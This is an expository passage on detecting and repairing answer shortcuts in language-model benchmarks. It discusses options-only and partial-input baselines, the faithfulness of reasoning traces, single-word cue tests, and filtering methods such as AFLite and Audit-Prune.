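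In experiments with Qwen, Llama and Mistral models, about 20% to 40% of decisions were choice-sensitive when the prompt listed the options. The figure was 50% to 60% when the model did not see the list and only scored each option as a continuation of the question. Models trained to follow instructions were generally less choice-sensitive than their base versions.

These figures do not show whether the model was doing anything wrong. If it had worked out from the options that the question was probably about renewable resources, it would strongly prefer trees before seeing the real question, and seeing it would barely change that preference. A model that always picked the odd one out could produce the same numbers.

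Balepur, Desai and Rudinger disagree. They compare the models to students with partial knowledge, who also rule out false statements and look for patterns when they guess. They argue that reconstructing a question and answering it uses the knowledge that the item tests, and sometimes more. They conclude that options-only accuracy alone cannot show that a dataset is flawed.

They are probably right about tests of knowledge. Suppose a model guesses that the hidden question asks for a renewable resource and has learned that trees are one. It would also have answered correctly with the question visible, so guessing the question adds nothing to its ordinary score. A model that has learned no science but always picks the only living thing on a list does make the benchmark misleading, because it gets a point it should not have.

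In a reading comprehension test, by contrast, a model that guesses the question in the James Lind item and answers it from prior knowledge of scurvy has taken a shortcut, however clever its reasoning, because it has not used the passage.

This weakens the conclusion of *No Question, No Passage, No Problem*, which hid both the passage and the question on five reading benchmarks. To explain why models still beat the majority baseline, the study had them either discard distractors one at a time or make up a context that would justify an option. Both strategies scored close to ordinary options-only accuracy, and the study concludes that the models were reasoning and not just exploiting flaws in the data. Similar accuracy is weak evidence of that, because two methods can get the same score by answering different items correctly. Even if the conclusion is right, a model that reasons about an imagined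 passage is not demonstrating reading comprehension.

Dataset builders can also make the question harder to guess from the options. *Possible Stories* uses the same set of options for several questions. Given only the options, a model trained and tested on it did worse than models trained and tested on RACE, QuAIL or CosmosQA.

### BenchMarker's rule

If guessing the question is harmless and using a shallow cue is not, builders need a way to separate them. Balepur and colleagues propose one in their toolkit, BenchMarker. It works in three steps:

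1. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each see only the options. They reason step by step, choose an answer and then guess the question.
2. GPT-5 judges whether the guessed question means the same as the real one.
3. The toolkit takes a majority vote of the three models. It reports a shortcut if they found the key but did not guess the question.

The second condition makes a large difference. The models solved 83% of the TruthfulQA items from the options alone, but the rule found shortcuts in only 6%. It found them in 12% of MMLU items and 31% of HellaSwag items.

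To check GPT-5's judgements, a researcher compared the guessed and real questions for 271 items. GPT-5 agreed with the researcher on 82% of them (kappa 0.61), while a judge that never reported a shortcut would have agreed on 64%. A second person labelled 50 items and agreed with the researcher on 84%, so GPT-5 agreed with the researcher about as often as another person did. This check covers only whether two questions mean the same thing. It does not show that the items reported by the rule contain a cue, or that the other items don't.

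The rule can easily miss a shortcut, because the models choose an answer before they guess the question. Suppose a model picks option B of the Lind item because it is the longest. When asked to guess the question, it might suggest "Which treatment worked best for the disease?" A judge would probably accept that as a match, and the rule would clear the item even though its correct answer can be picked out by length.

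TruthfulQA is especially prone to this error because its options often repeat the subject of the question. For example, both answers to the question about watermelon seeds make the question easy to guess. A model could choose the true answer because it knows some biology or because unexciting answers tend to be correct in this benchmark. The guessed question would match in either case, so the fall from 83% to 6% is little evidence of how the models chose.

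The rule can also flag shortcuts that do not exist. Suppose a benchmark of four-option items has no shortcuts, and the three models can work out the question and answer for 30% of the items and guess independently on the rest. A single model would score 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.25 = 47.5%, close to GPT-5 Mini's 49% on MMLU. At least two of the three models would guess correctly on 15.6% of the remaining items, which is 11% of the benchmark. Their guessed questions would rarely match, so the rule would flag shortcuts in about 11% of the items. The rule's actual figure for MMLU is 12%, so lucky guesses could account for nearly all of it.

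A benchmark builder could test for this using only the items where the models guessed the question wrong. Without a shortcut, the models should choose the correct answer no more often than they choose the average distractor. Any excess would be better evidence of a shortcut than the raw count.

Results with the questions visible are also consistent with many false alarms. Averaged over the 12 benchmarks, ten models scored 73% on the items reported as having shortcuts and 77% on the others, though one might expect useful cues to make items easier. BenchMarker's developers take the result as evidence that options-only accuracy exaggerates the problem, but it could equally mean that the rule often picks the wrong items.

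The rule is too lenient for a reading benchmark because it accepts items that a model can answer from memory after guessing the question. Builders of reading tests would do better to inspect every item that a model consistently answers correctly from the options alone.

### How far to trust the written reasoning

The argument that models use harmless strategies depends largely on what they write about their choices. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger checked these reasoning traces in three ways and call them "soft evidence".

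Models usually gave the same answer with and without a written reasoning trace. Asking for a trace therefore does not change their behaviour much, which makes the traces more relevant to the ordinary test. But a model that would have chosen the same option anyway may have written the trace to justify a choice it had already made.

GPT-5 could also predict a model's chosen option from its trace more than 90% of the time. The traces therefore support the chosen answers, which would also be true of made-up justifications.

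Finally, the researchers altered 42 ARC items that the models had solved. They duplicated the correct option, added a synonym of it, replaced it with nonsense such as "banana", or made it factually wrong. The models always changed their answer or mentioned the alteration. This is the most informative of the three checks, but the changes were hard to overlook, and a model that mentions them might still not mention a slight preference for long options.

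Sorting the traces into strategies also takes some judgement. In one trace, a model had to choose between a bar graph, a line graph, a scatterplot and a stem-and-leaf plot. It suggested the question might ask which best shows a distribution, but then picked the stem-and-leaf plot because it was the least common. The researchers present this as a sign of a flawed item, although the model had also proposed a sensible question.

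Changing the suspected cue and retesting gives better evidence than the trace alone. One ARC item asks what could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, and the options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the car engine, the correct answer, and wrote that the other three belonged in a kitchen. The researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is also correct. Gemini then chose the glass bottle, because the other options now had to do with heating or preserving food. The cue given in the first trace was apparently the real one, but the researchers report this experiment for only one item.

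## What passing or failing a check establishes

Researchers could work out why Gemini picked the car engine only because they changed the item and reran the model. Most checks produce only a score, which builders can easily overinterpret. A near-chance score shows only that one solver, with the input and training it had, found no usable shortcut. An above-chance score shows that a solver can get some items right in an unintended way, but not that any particular model does so when it sees the whole item.

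### Shortcuts that partial-input tests miss

In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) built two artificial datasets to show how these tests can miss an obvious shortcut. Both start from SNLI's premise-hypothesis pairs, which are labelled entailment, neutral or contradiction.

One constructed dataset contains three copies of each premise-hypothesis pair, each with a different label and with the premise replaced by the name of that label. A hypothesis-only classifier receives the same hypothesis with three different labels, so it cannot get more than one in three right. A classifier that also receives the premise can get the label from it directly.

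A premise-only test would detect this trick, so the other dataset has one code word added to the premise and another to the hypothesis. The combination of the two words determines the label.

| Code word in the premise | B in the hypothesis | D in the hypothesis | F in the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| C | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| E | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

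Each label occurs once in every row and column, so neither code word alone gives any information about the label. In the most extreme version, the dataset contains only these nine combinations. Every partial-input test then gives chance accuracy, while a nine-entry lookup table scores 100%.

Ordinary reading questions can pass checks that hide the passage or the question and still be answerable by word matching. Suppose a benchmark has two options per item and uses each passage twice, once to ask which of two remedies it mentions and once to ask which it does not mention. A solver without the passage can only guess. A solver without the question can see which remedy the passage mentions but not which one is the answer, so it must guess too, and both score 50% on average. A program given the whole item can answer every question correctly by choosing the remedy that appears in the passage,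 or the other one if the question contains "not".

The item about James Lind has a milder version of the problem. Its correct answer is almost a copy of a sentence in the passage, which a solver can notice only by seeing both the passage and the options. No-passage and options-only tests both leave out the passage, so neither can replace a count of shared words.

Feng and colleagues also looked for such cues in the real SNLI. A classifier based on BERT, a language model from 2018, scored 88.3% with both sentences and 70.1% with the hypothesis alone. Adding only the premise's last noun raised the hypothesis-only score to 74.6%. In one pair, the premise describes a boy smiling at the camera and the hypothesis is that he is crying. The classifier predicted entailment from the hypothesis alone. It correctly predicted contradiction when it was also given the word "camera", apparently because people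 who face the camera in SNLI's captions are often smiling.

Feng and colleagues say the gain amounts to solving 15% of the examples that the hypothesis-only model got wrong. This is a net figure (4.5 points out of 29.9), so the classifier may have solved more of those examples while getting wrong some that the hypothesis-only model got right. They consider the extra noun useless to a human reader, which is debatable, since a person might also guess that someone near a camera is posing happily. Such a guess is certainly not the reasoning that SNLI is meant to test, though. The gain is small compared with what the hypothesis alone reveals, but it comes from a single noun, and other combinations could reveal more.

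A solver's score depends on its training as well as its input. Qwen3-4B did much better at answering MMLU-Pro from the answer options, without the questions, after training than with prompting alone. A benchmark builder who reports a near-chance score should state what input the solver received and how it was trained.

### Whether models use the cues

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, questioned whether a model's success without the context shows that a model trained on the full input ignores it. They imagine a person learning a task from examples that contain giveaways. If the relevant context is hidden, the person has to rely on the giveaways, but with all the information the same person might learn to do the task properly.

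To test whether this holds for a model, they trained RoBERTa on SNLI with and without the premises. It scored 91% with them and 70% without. They then selected test pairs that either the hypothesis-only model or a bag-of-words model had labelled correctly, since these probably contained a cue. For 300 of these pairs, one researcher rewrote the premise so that a different label became correct, and left the hypothesis unchanged. For example, the hypothesis that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert contradicted a premise about a girl walking an ox in a green field. In the new premise, the ox carries her through the Sahara. A model that relied on the hypothesis would keep its old answer and get the new pair wrong.

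The table shows the accuracy of the ordinary model, which had been trained on both sentences. Each figure is based on 50 pairs.

| Original label | Changed to entailment | Changed to neutral | Changed to contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | – | 76% | 76% |
| Neutral | 42% | – | 78% |
| Contradiction | 90% | 78% | – |

The average is 73%, so the model used the premises. Results were similar on 300 items from a related task, in which a model decides whether an extra sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely. Accuracy was about 75%, compared with 82% on the ordinary test and 50% for guessing.

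The paper describes accuracy on the edited examples as consistently above 70%, but its table includes a result of 42%, not much better than the 33% expected from guessing. The model may have kept treating an added purpose or cause as a sign of neutrality even when the new premise confirmed it. The fall from 91% to 73% also suggests that the cues had some influence, although the edited pairs may simply be harder. The second half of the paper's title is therefore too strong. The paper concludes more carefully that a high partial-input score is a warning that a model might be ignoring the context, not proof that it is.

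The experiment also does not show how the model solved the original pairs. When the premise and the cue point to the same label, a model that uses both gives the same answer as a model that uses only one. So even a model that uses the premise can correctly label pairs that it would have got wrong without the cue.

Rewriting premises by hand is slow. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues, 2023) automates a cruder version of the test by replacing each premise with one from a randomly chosen pair. The new premise is usually unrelated to the hypothesis, so a model that had answered "entailment" or "contradiction" should switch to "neutral". The model's attentiveness is the share of answers that change.

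On MultiNLI, a hypothesis-only model reached 61.7%, compared with 35.4% for always choosing the most common label, and the attentiveness of trained models ranged from 47% to 82%. On three reading-comprehension datasets, attentiveness was above 95%, even though the partial-input scores were also high. One of those scores, a reported 98.5% on SQuAD 2.0 from the questions alone, is hard to believe because the answers are extracts from the passages. The attentiveness figures do not depend on that score, but the comparison between attentiveness and partial-input scores does.

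Prompting can change the result too. GPT-3's attentiveness on MultiNLI fell from 92.9% with no solved examples in the prompt to 62.0% with three for each label, while its accuracy rose. Elazar and colleagues suspect that GPT-3 had memorised the benchmark, but this does not obviously explain why solved examples would lower its attentiveness.

A model can score high on attentiveness without understanding what it reads. A word-matching program would choose option B of the Lind item with the original passage and probably another option with a random one, so it would seem attentive. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. For a four-option reading test, rewriting the passage so that a distractor becomes the correct answer would be more informative. If the Lind passage said that the men who ate fruit stayed ill while most of those who slept on deck got better, option C, about fresh air,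 would be correct. A model that still chose B would probably be relying on memory. The new passage should not repeat the wording of option C, or a word-matching program would pass again.

Even direct tests of whether a model relies on a cue can give conflicting results. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) tested a larger RoBERTa on sentence pairs that share most of their words but in which the first sentence does not entail the second. The model got 93.6% of such pairs right in MultiNLI, but only 56.2% in HANS, a dataset built to expose reliance on word overlap. HANS has many sentences with grammar that is rare in MultiNLI, such as the passive voice, so some of the errors may come from unfamiliar grammar.

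Psychologists had a similar dispute about the SAT. Katz's group criticised the reading questions mainly because students' scores with and without the passages were highly correlated, and defended this criticism in *The SAT Reading Task in Question*. In *Construct Validity of the Scholastic Assessment Test*, Freedle and Kostin (1996) reanalysed several of the critical studies and examined how other questions provide context for guessing.

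The correlation between SAT scores with and without the passages may arise because students use the same tricks on both tasks, or because good readers are better at both. A separate measure of reading, such as written summaries of new texts, would help to distinguish these explanations. If the ordinary SAT score predicted the quality of the summaries much better than the no-passage score did, the passages would be making the score a better measure of comprehension.

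### Testing single words

A benchmark builder who finds a cue still has to decide whether it is a fault. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) take the strict position in *Competency Problems* that no single word in a test of language understanding should give any information about the answer. The word "amazing" usually appears in positive film reviews, but a reviewer can write that a film was far from amazing, or use the word sarcastically, so a competent reader works out the meaning from the context. Gardner and colleagues accept that a program for sorting reviews can reasonably use the correlation, and object only when the aim is to test understanding.

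They call a task a competency problem if all labels are equally likely given any single word. To explain why real datasets depart from this, they imagine a writer who draws examples from a perfectly balanced source with two labels. Whenever an example combines a certain word with the "wrong" label, the writer rejects it with probability *r*. Among the remaining examples that contain the word, the other label has the share

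*p* = 1/(2 − *r*).

If the writer rejects half of these examples, the share rises from 50% to 67%. Collecting more data from the same writer makes the bias easier to detect but does not reduce it.

The test for each word compares the observed share with the share expected by chance:

*z* = (*p̂* − *p*₀)/√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)/*n*),

where *p̂* is the share of the word's *n* occurrences that have a given label, and *p*₀ is 1 divided by the number of labels. For a multiple-choice benchmark, *p*₀ would be the chance level and *p̂* the share of options containing the word that are keys. For the word "no" in the two-option version of TruthfulQA, *p̂* is 0.80 and *z* is 9.3. For "nothing", which is rarer but occurs only in true answers, *z* is 7.8.

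Testing thousands of words produces many false alarms, so Gardner and colleagues apply a Bonferroni correction. For the 28,000 different words in SNLI, this puts the threshold for *z* at about 5. A word that occurs 50 times then counts as a cue only if about 66% of the examples containing it have the same label, while 34.4% is enough for a word that occurs 50,000 times, barely more than the 33.3% expected by chance. The test therefore flags ordinary words such as "for", "to" and "near" along with obvious cues such as "nobody".

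Gardner and colleagues argue that even slight associations between words and labels affect models. They gave single words, with no other text, to a model trained on SNLI. The model assigned each label a probability 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the 50 words most strongly associated with that label than for the 50 least associated. But the strongly associated words probably included giveaways as well as common words with slight associations, and the researchers acknowledge that a model may treat a word differently in a real sentence. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that a word like "for" makes much difference.

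On a small benchmark, by contrast, the test can miss words that are in the keys much more often than chance predicts. Suppose the options of 900 four-option items contain 3,000 different words, so that the threshold is about 4.5. A word that occurs in 30 options would be in 7 or 8 keys by chance, but the test would flag it only if it were in about 19. A word in 15 keys, twice as many as expected, would pass.

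Other researchers have objected that real language is full of legitimate correlations. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, gives the example of reviews whose writers like pizza, so both "pizza" and "amazing" are correlated with praise. In "the pizza was amazing", changing "pizza" to "movie" leaves the opinion the same, but changing "amazing" to "greasy" reverses it. A test that counts words cannot distinguish the misleading cue, "pizza", from the legitimate one, "amazing".

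Removing every correlation between words and labels would produce very strange text. If one in ten sentences that use "delicious" to describe food negates the word, then it indicates praise 90% of the time. To make it uninformative, a benchmark builder would have to negate half of its uses. Eisenstein concludes that deciding which correlations are harmful requires knowledge of the task.

Joshi and colleagues make a similar distinction by asking whether changing a feature would change the correct label, and whether adding it to an example would be enough to produce the label. For a director's name in a film review, the answer to both is usually no, so the name is irrelevant. Changing "not" often does change the label, but adding it often isn't enough to produce the label. Even a perfect reader has to use the word, but must combine it with the rest of the sentence.

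In multiple-choice tests, answer length is an irrelevant cue, because adding words to a distractor does not make it correct. Word overlap with the passage is harder to judge, because some correct answers, such as a character's name, have to repeat words from it.

*On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) shows that the single-word test can also be too lenient. Its toy dataset labels "very good" and "not bad" as positive, and "very bad" and "not good" as negative. Each word occurs equally often with both labels, so the dataset passes, but a model can memorise the four pairs and then fail on "not very good". Balancing pairs of words would remove this shortcut but leave longer combinations, and balancing every combination would leave nothing to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky also warn that too much balancing removes useful default assumptions, such as that people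 are happy to receive a gift. This concern applies mainly to training data, and a reading test can reasonably exclude items that a solver could answer from such assumptions.

The critics have the better argument about what counts as a fault. Gardner and colleagues' test is still a quick way to find words worth examining, but benchmark builders should not use it to decide whether a benchmark is acceptable.

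### What the checks leave out

All of these checks test for the same threat to validity, which is the presence of cues that let a solver succeed without the ability in question. The checklist by Bean and colleagues has eight recommendations, and these checks mainly address the one to measure the intended ability and nothing else. A benchmark can follow that recommendation well and still be a poor measure.

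A benchmark can pass these checks because its answer keys are wrong. If someone assigned the keys at random, they would not differ systematically from the distractors, so classifiers would find no real pattern, solvers without the passage would score at chance, and the benchmark would pass every check while measuring nothing. Errors in a smaller share of the keys also tend to hide shortcuts, because a solver that finds the intended answer gets no credit when the key is wrong. A near-chance partial-input score is therefore reassuring only if capable readers do well on the whole item. Belebele's creators scored high on a sample of its English questions, which is some evidence that most of the keys are right, though the creators were hardly independent judges.

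These checks can also miss memorised items. A no-passage test can catch some of them, but a model may recall an answer only when it sees the passage. Word counts and weak classifiers cannot show what another model has memorised. Bean and colleagues recommend keeping some items secret and testing for contamination directly. They cite GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. When researchers wrote new questions of the same kind, models did significantly worse on them. GSM8K asks for written answers, so cues in the options cannot explain the drop.

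A benchmark can also cover too little of the ability it is meant to measure. Belebele's questions are designed not to need several steps of reasoning, so even a perfect score would not show that a model can follow a long argument. Bean and colleagues give a similar example from AIME, a mathematics competition that does not allow calculators. Its problems use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so scores may not predict how a model handles larger numbers. Of the benchmarks they reviewed, 12.3% took their items only from readily available data, which makes such gaps more likely.

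Finally, passing the checks does not show that a score predicts anything outside the benchmark. Psychologists look for convergent validity, meaning that tests of the same ability agree, and discriminant validity, meaning that tests of different abilities agree less. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies both ideas to language models. Models that do well on one reading comprehension test should do well on another, and scores on the two should agree more closely with each other than with scores on a mathematics test.

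Such correlations do not replace checking for shortcuts. If the correct answer tends to be the longest option in two reading tests, their scores could correlate closely because models exploit length on both. Comparing scores with performance in real use would avoid this particular problem, but only 31.2% of the benchmarks reviewed by Bean and colleagues included a comparison with a more realistic setting.

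### What a builder can claim

The table gives the strongest claim that each result supports by itself, assuming that the builder used enough items and scored them correctly.

| Result | Strongest claim it supports |
|---|---|
| Keys and distractors have nearly equal averages on a feature such as overlap | The averages are similar on that feature, although a rule that uses it may still work |
| A fixed rule, such as choosing the longest option, beats chance | A solver that followed this rule would gain that many points without understanding the items |
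| A single word is significantly more common in keys | The word is a cue in this dataset, and someone has to judge whether it is a legitimate one |
| A weak classifier scores near chance on new items after fitting its training data | This type of classifier found no useful pattern in the features and the number of items it had |
| A weak classifier scores well above chance on new items | The features it used help to predict the keys in this dataset |
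| A model scores near chance without the passage | This version of the model, with this prompt or training, gained little from knowledge, memory or cues in the visible text |
| A model scores well above chance without the passage | This model can answer some items without reading the passage, but may still use the passage when it has it |
| A model scores well above chance from the options alone | The options help this model find the key, through a cue, memory or relevant knowledge |
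| A model usually changes its answer correctly when someone rewrites the passage | The model uses the passage on items like these, although cues may still influence it |
| All the checks come out near chance, and independent readers do well on the whole items | The shortcuts tested explain little of the scores, and most of the keys are probably right |

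## Repairing a dataset that fails

Shortcuts are easiest to fix while the writers are still writing the questions. Later, a builder can rewrite answer options, delete items or drop the options altogether, but each of these fixes can lose good items or create new cues.

### The habits of item writers

Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar (2022), in *Cascading Biases*, examined whether weak items came from the habits of the people who wrote them. They had 73 online workers write 1,225 four-option questions about the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles. The instructions asked for challenging questions that nobody could answer from the question alone or the passage alone. They did not work very well, as RoBERTa scored 42.4% without the passages and 59.5% without the questions. Corrected for guessing, these scores correspond to solvable shares of about 23% and 46%.

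The researchers logged each worker's time and keystrokes and measured six habits:

- spending little time on an item
- typing little or writing short questions
- entering the correct answer before the distractors
- taking the answer from the first or last sentence of the passage
- reusing the same wording from one question to the next
- copying long stretches of the passage

The researchers averaged each measure over a worker's items and checked how often weak solvers succeeded on those items. The solvers were a word-overlap classifier, RoBERTa with parts of the item hidden, and one of the researchers, who saw each passage for only 30 seconds. These solvers did better on items by workers who showed these habits most strongly. The last four habits were the most useful predictors, while time and effort predicted little, so a builder can't find the weak writers by timing them.

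A worker's average was a much better predictor than the same measure on a single item, partly because an average over about 17 items is less noisy. It can also reveal a worker's habits. A worker who always enters the correct answer first may be putting less thought into the distractors, which can't be inferred from one item with the answer in first position. Shuffling the options hides that habit from solvers, but the builder can still use the original order to help decide whose items to read closely.

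Malaviya and colleagues found no simple cause for the habits, which were nearly unrelated to passage length, the density of names in the passage and the number of items a worker had already written. They did not test whether feedback to the workers would help. Dismissing everyone with a bad score is not practical, since 68% of the workers had items in the worst quarter on at least one measure. Reading more items by the workers with the most extreme averages seems better, especially if the builder collects items in rounds, as Belebele's builders did.

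### Writing rules from education

Teachers have long had rules for writing multiple-choice items. Balepur and colleagues built 19 of them into BenchMarker, their toolkit for finding flawed items. The rules have four main aims.

| Aim | Examples |
|---|---|
| Clear wording | State the question plainly; avoid vague words such as "mostly" |
| Correct format | Have one right answer; make every distractor plausible |
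| No giveaways | Make every option fit the question grammatically |
| No traps | Put numbers in order; avoid "none of the above" |

A grammatical giveaway can be as small as the word "an" at the end of a question, which lets a solver rule out every option that starts with a consonant.

Most of the violations that BenchMarker finds have little to do with shortcuts. The five most common are ambiguous questions, indirect questions, unclear language, grammatical mismatches and implausible distractors, and only the last two help a guesser. Across 12 benchmarks, ten models averaged 75% on items that broke at least two writing rules and 83% on the others. Bad writing seems to make an item harder more often than it reveals the answer. The rules are worth following, but a dataset that follows them still needs the checks for shortcuts.

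Shuffling the answer options is a common repair, but a builder who follows the rule of listing numerical options in order cannot shuffle them. The builder should check that the correct answer is not usually one of the middle values.

### Rewriting the options

The item about James Lind, whose long key copies the passage, shows why rewriting is difficult. A builder could replace the options with these:

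> A. All six remedies worked about equally well.
> B. Citrus fruit cured the disease most quickly.
> C. Lemon juice failed to help the crews.
> D. The twelve sailors recovered without any remedy.

Every option now has seven words. Options C and D each share five words with the passage, and A and B share only one, so a program that counts matches will choose a wrong answer.

The new version also has faults. Option B is the only one that names a successful remedy, which a solver might notice without the passage. Anyone who knows about scurvy can still choose it. If option A had said that *most* remedies worked about equally well, it might have been correct too, because the passage does not compare the other five. If the builder rewrote every item this way, the key would tend to overlap least with its passage, which would be a new shortcut.

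Language models can write distractors much faster than people, but the results have been poor. HellaSwag's builders repeatedly replaced machine-written endings that a classifier could easily reject. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, warn that this process can leave a difference in style between human and machine text. Chandak and colleagues got 87% on HellaSwag with a classifier given only the endings, and this difference probably explains much of that score. They also tested a version of MMLU with questions and options written by a language model. Given only the options, their classifier scored 61% on this version and 39% on the original.

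MMLU-Pro's machine-written distractors also introduced new faults. According to Balepur and colleagues, the share of items with implausible distractors rose from 7% in MMLU to 17% in MMLU-Pro, and the share with a distractor that is actually correct rose from 10% to 22%. One question asks how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The answer key says "zero", but one of the added distractors, "does not change", means the same thing. Models that choose it are marked wrong. Since MMLU-Pro was meant to lower scores, a builder who looked only at accuracy would have counted the resulting drop as a success.

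Asking a model to repair faulty items did not work well either. Balepur and colleagues gave three language models TruthfulQA items along with the errors that BenchMarker had found in them. The share of items with at least two errors fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but 56% to 68% of the items gained a new error. Some of these new errors may be false reports by BenchMarker. If it wrongly reported a violation 4% of the time for each of its 19 rules, it would report at least one error in about 54% of perfect items. A person should therefore read every rewritten item, which removes much of the work saved by using a model.

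### Removing predictable items

Deleting items is simpler because nobody has to write or verify new text. AFLite, a widely used method, first appeared in *WinoGrande* (2019), a large collection of Winograd schemas. It works as follows:

1. Fine-tune a language model on a small sample of items, then discard the sample. Use the model to turn each remaining item into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its text.
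2. Split the remaining items at random into a training part and a test part. Train a linear classifier on the first and record its answers on the second. Repeat this many times with new splits.
3. Calculate each item's predictability score, the number of correct predictions divided by the number of times it was in the test part.
4. Remove a fixed number of items with the highest scores, as long as those scores reach a chosen threshold.
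5. Go back to step 2 with the items that are left. Stop when too few items reach the threshold or the dataset has shrunk to its minimum size.

An item that the classifiers got right in 18 of 20 attempts would score 0.9 and probably be removed early.

Le Bras and colleagues used AFLite to cut SNLI's training set from 550,000 sentence pairs to 92,000 and filtered the evaluation pairs as well. RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 92.6% to 62.6%. With the premises hidden, it fell from 72.0% to 48.5%, still well above the third expected from guessing. Retraining the classifiers after each removal made the filtering more effective. When the researchers removed the same number of items in one step, using a single model, RoBERTa still scored 72.1%.

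Results on HANS, the separate dataset built to expose reliance on word overlap, are better evidence that the filter removed the right items than a lower score is. On one group of HANS sentence pairs, RoBERTa scored 28.2% after training on all of SNLI and 46.3% after training on a filtered set of 182,000 pairs. It scored only 19.6% after training on 182,000 random pairs. The filter had apparently removed many examples that taught the model to rely on overlap.

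AFLite's main weakness as a way to repair a benchmark is that its classifiers are usually given the whole item, so it can remove fair but easy questions along with those that have shortcuts. Human accuracy on SNLI fell from 88.1% to 77.8% after filtering, and Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that they may have lost some genuinely easy items.

Wrong keys could also explain part of the fall. A classifier rarely predicts them, so the filter tends to keep the items that have them. Suppose 50 of 1,000 items have wrong keys. If a filter removes 500 items, all with correct keys, the share of wrong keys rises from 5% to 10%. A builder should check the keys of the surviving items, even if they passed an earlier check.

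AFLite also needs a lot of data. WinoGrande used 6,000 of its 53,000 items for the first step and then threw them away. A benchmark with 900 questions, such as Belebele, could hardly spare enough.

### Removing a known cue

If a builder knows which cue is the problem, a narrower filter may be enough. Namjoo and colleagues developed one called Audit-Prune for TruthfulQA, where six surface features, mainly the number of negations, had separated true answers from false ones with an AUC of 0.715. It starts by fitting a logistic regression to the six features. It then gives each pair of answers the score

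*b* = Σ |*β*ⱼ| × |*d*ⱼ|,

where *β*ⱼ is the regression's weight for feature *j*, and *d*ⱼ is the difference between the true and false answer on that feature, measured in standard deviations. The sum includes only features on which the pair differs in the same direction as the dataset does on average. A pair whose true answer has more negations gets a high score, because it follows the pattern. If the false answer has more, negation adds nothing to the score, and the pair is likely to stay and help balance the rest.

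The program removes the pair with the highest score, refits the regression and repeats until the cross-validated AUC is no higher than a chosen limit. It then goes through the removed pairs and restores any it can without exceeding the limit. With a limit of 0.53, it kept 476 of the 790 pairs, and the AUC fell to 0.528. Recalculating the scores after each removal was essential, because a simpler version that ranked all the pairs once could not get the AUC below 0.58, however many it removed.

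The table compares three ways to reduce TruthfulQA to 476 pairs. The last column shows how closely the ranking of 14 models on each reduced set matches that on the full benchmark, where 1 means an identical order.

| Method | AUC from the six features | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Audit-Prune | 0.528 | 0.915 |
| AFLite | 0.603 | 0.951 |
| Random removal | 0.715 | 0.945 |

As Namjoo and colleagues note, Audit-Prune's advantage over AFLite is unsurprising because the table compares both methods on the six features that Audit-Prune was designed to balance. AFLite worked from embeddings and was not designed to balance those features. A fairer comparison would use a probe that neither method had used, such as a language model trained on the answers alone.

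The researchers ran one partly independent test. They trained nine classifiers on the full benchmark and again on the cleaned set of 476 pairs, then tested them on 131 new pairs that reversed the usual surface pattern. Five of the nine did significantly better when trained on the cleaned set. The classifier based on Llama 3.2 3B rose from 26.7% to 45.0%, while training on random sets of 476 pairs left it at 24.2%. Classifiers evidently learn less of the misleading style from the cleaned set. But the new pairs reverse the same six features, so they can't show whether other cues remain.

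### Why random removal is the right comparison

Removing items can change a score even if they are chosen at random. A probe or model trained on fewer items usually does worse. RoBERTa's accuracy on SNLI fell from 92.6% to 88.3% when Le Bras and colleagues trained it on a random subset of 92,000 pairs, so the smaller training set probably accounts for about four points of the 30-point fall after filtering. Small test sets also produce more variable scores and rankings. A builder can separate these effects from those of removing particular items by deleting the same number at random, many times, and comparing the results with those from the filtered dataset.

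Brown and colleagues filtered the video benchmark VSI-Bench, using separate filters for each type of question, based on statistics of the answers. For questions about an object's size, for example, the filter measured how close the answer was to the average for that kind of object. The longest side of a dishwasher averages 90 cm in this benchmark, with a standard deviation of only 3 cm, so a model can answer without watching the video.

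The filters removed 2,768 of the 5,130 questions, or 54%. The researchers then retested a video model they had trained on similar questions. Its score without the video fell from 44.7 to 32.0, and its score with the video fell from 57.1 to 48.7, so the gap grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points.

They also tried iterative pruning, an automatic method that follows the same loop as AFLite. However, its probe uses only the text of the question and options, so it does not remove a question merely because the video makes it easy. The table shows the gap after each method removed 54% of the questions.

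| Method | Gap between scores with and without the video |
|---|---|
| No removal | 12.4 |
| Random removal | about 12.4 |
| Iterative pruning within each question type | 14.1 to 14.7 |
| Hand-written filters | 16.7 |

Both targeted methods did better than random removal. The hand-written filters beat the automatic method, so knowing how the questions were generated seems to have helped. A milder automatic version that removed 19.5% of the questions performed almost the same as random removal.

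Filtering widened the percentage gap but lost more than a third of the gain that came from vision. On the full benchmark, the model answered about 636 more questions correctly with the videos than without them (12.4% of 5,130). On the filtered version, it answered about 394 more (16.7% of 2,362). Removing the same number of questions at random would have left a gain of only about 293, so the filters were better than chance at keeping useful questions, but rewriting the questions they removed might have saved more.

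Comparing the results with random removal also guards against seeing an improvement where there is none. Brown and colleagues' probe had found few patterns to learn in MMMU. When they pruned 100 of its 900 questions, the gap for one model rose from 6.7 to 7.5 points. This modest apparent improvement was within the range of 4.6 to 8.8 points produced by 1,000 random removals of the same size.

### Coverage and rankings after removal

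A filtered benchmark may no longer test the same mix of abilities. The VSI-Bench filters removed 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2% of the easy ones. A model's overall score on the filtered version therefore depends more on easy direction questions than on medium ones. Brown and colleagues recommend using the filtered version as a separate benchmark, not as a replacement for the original.

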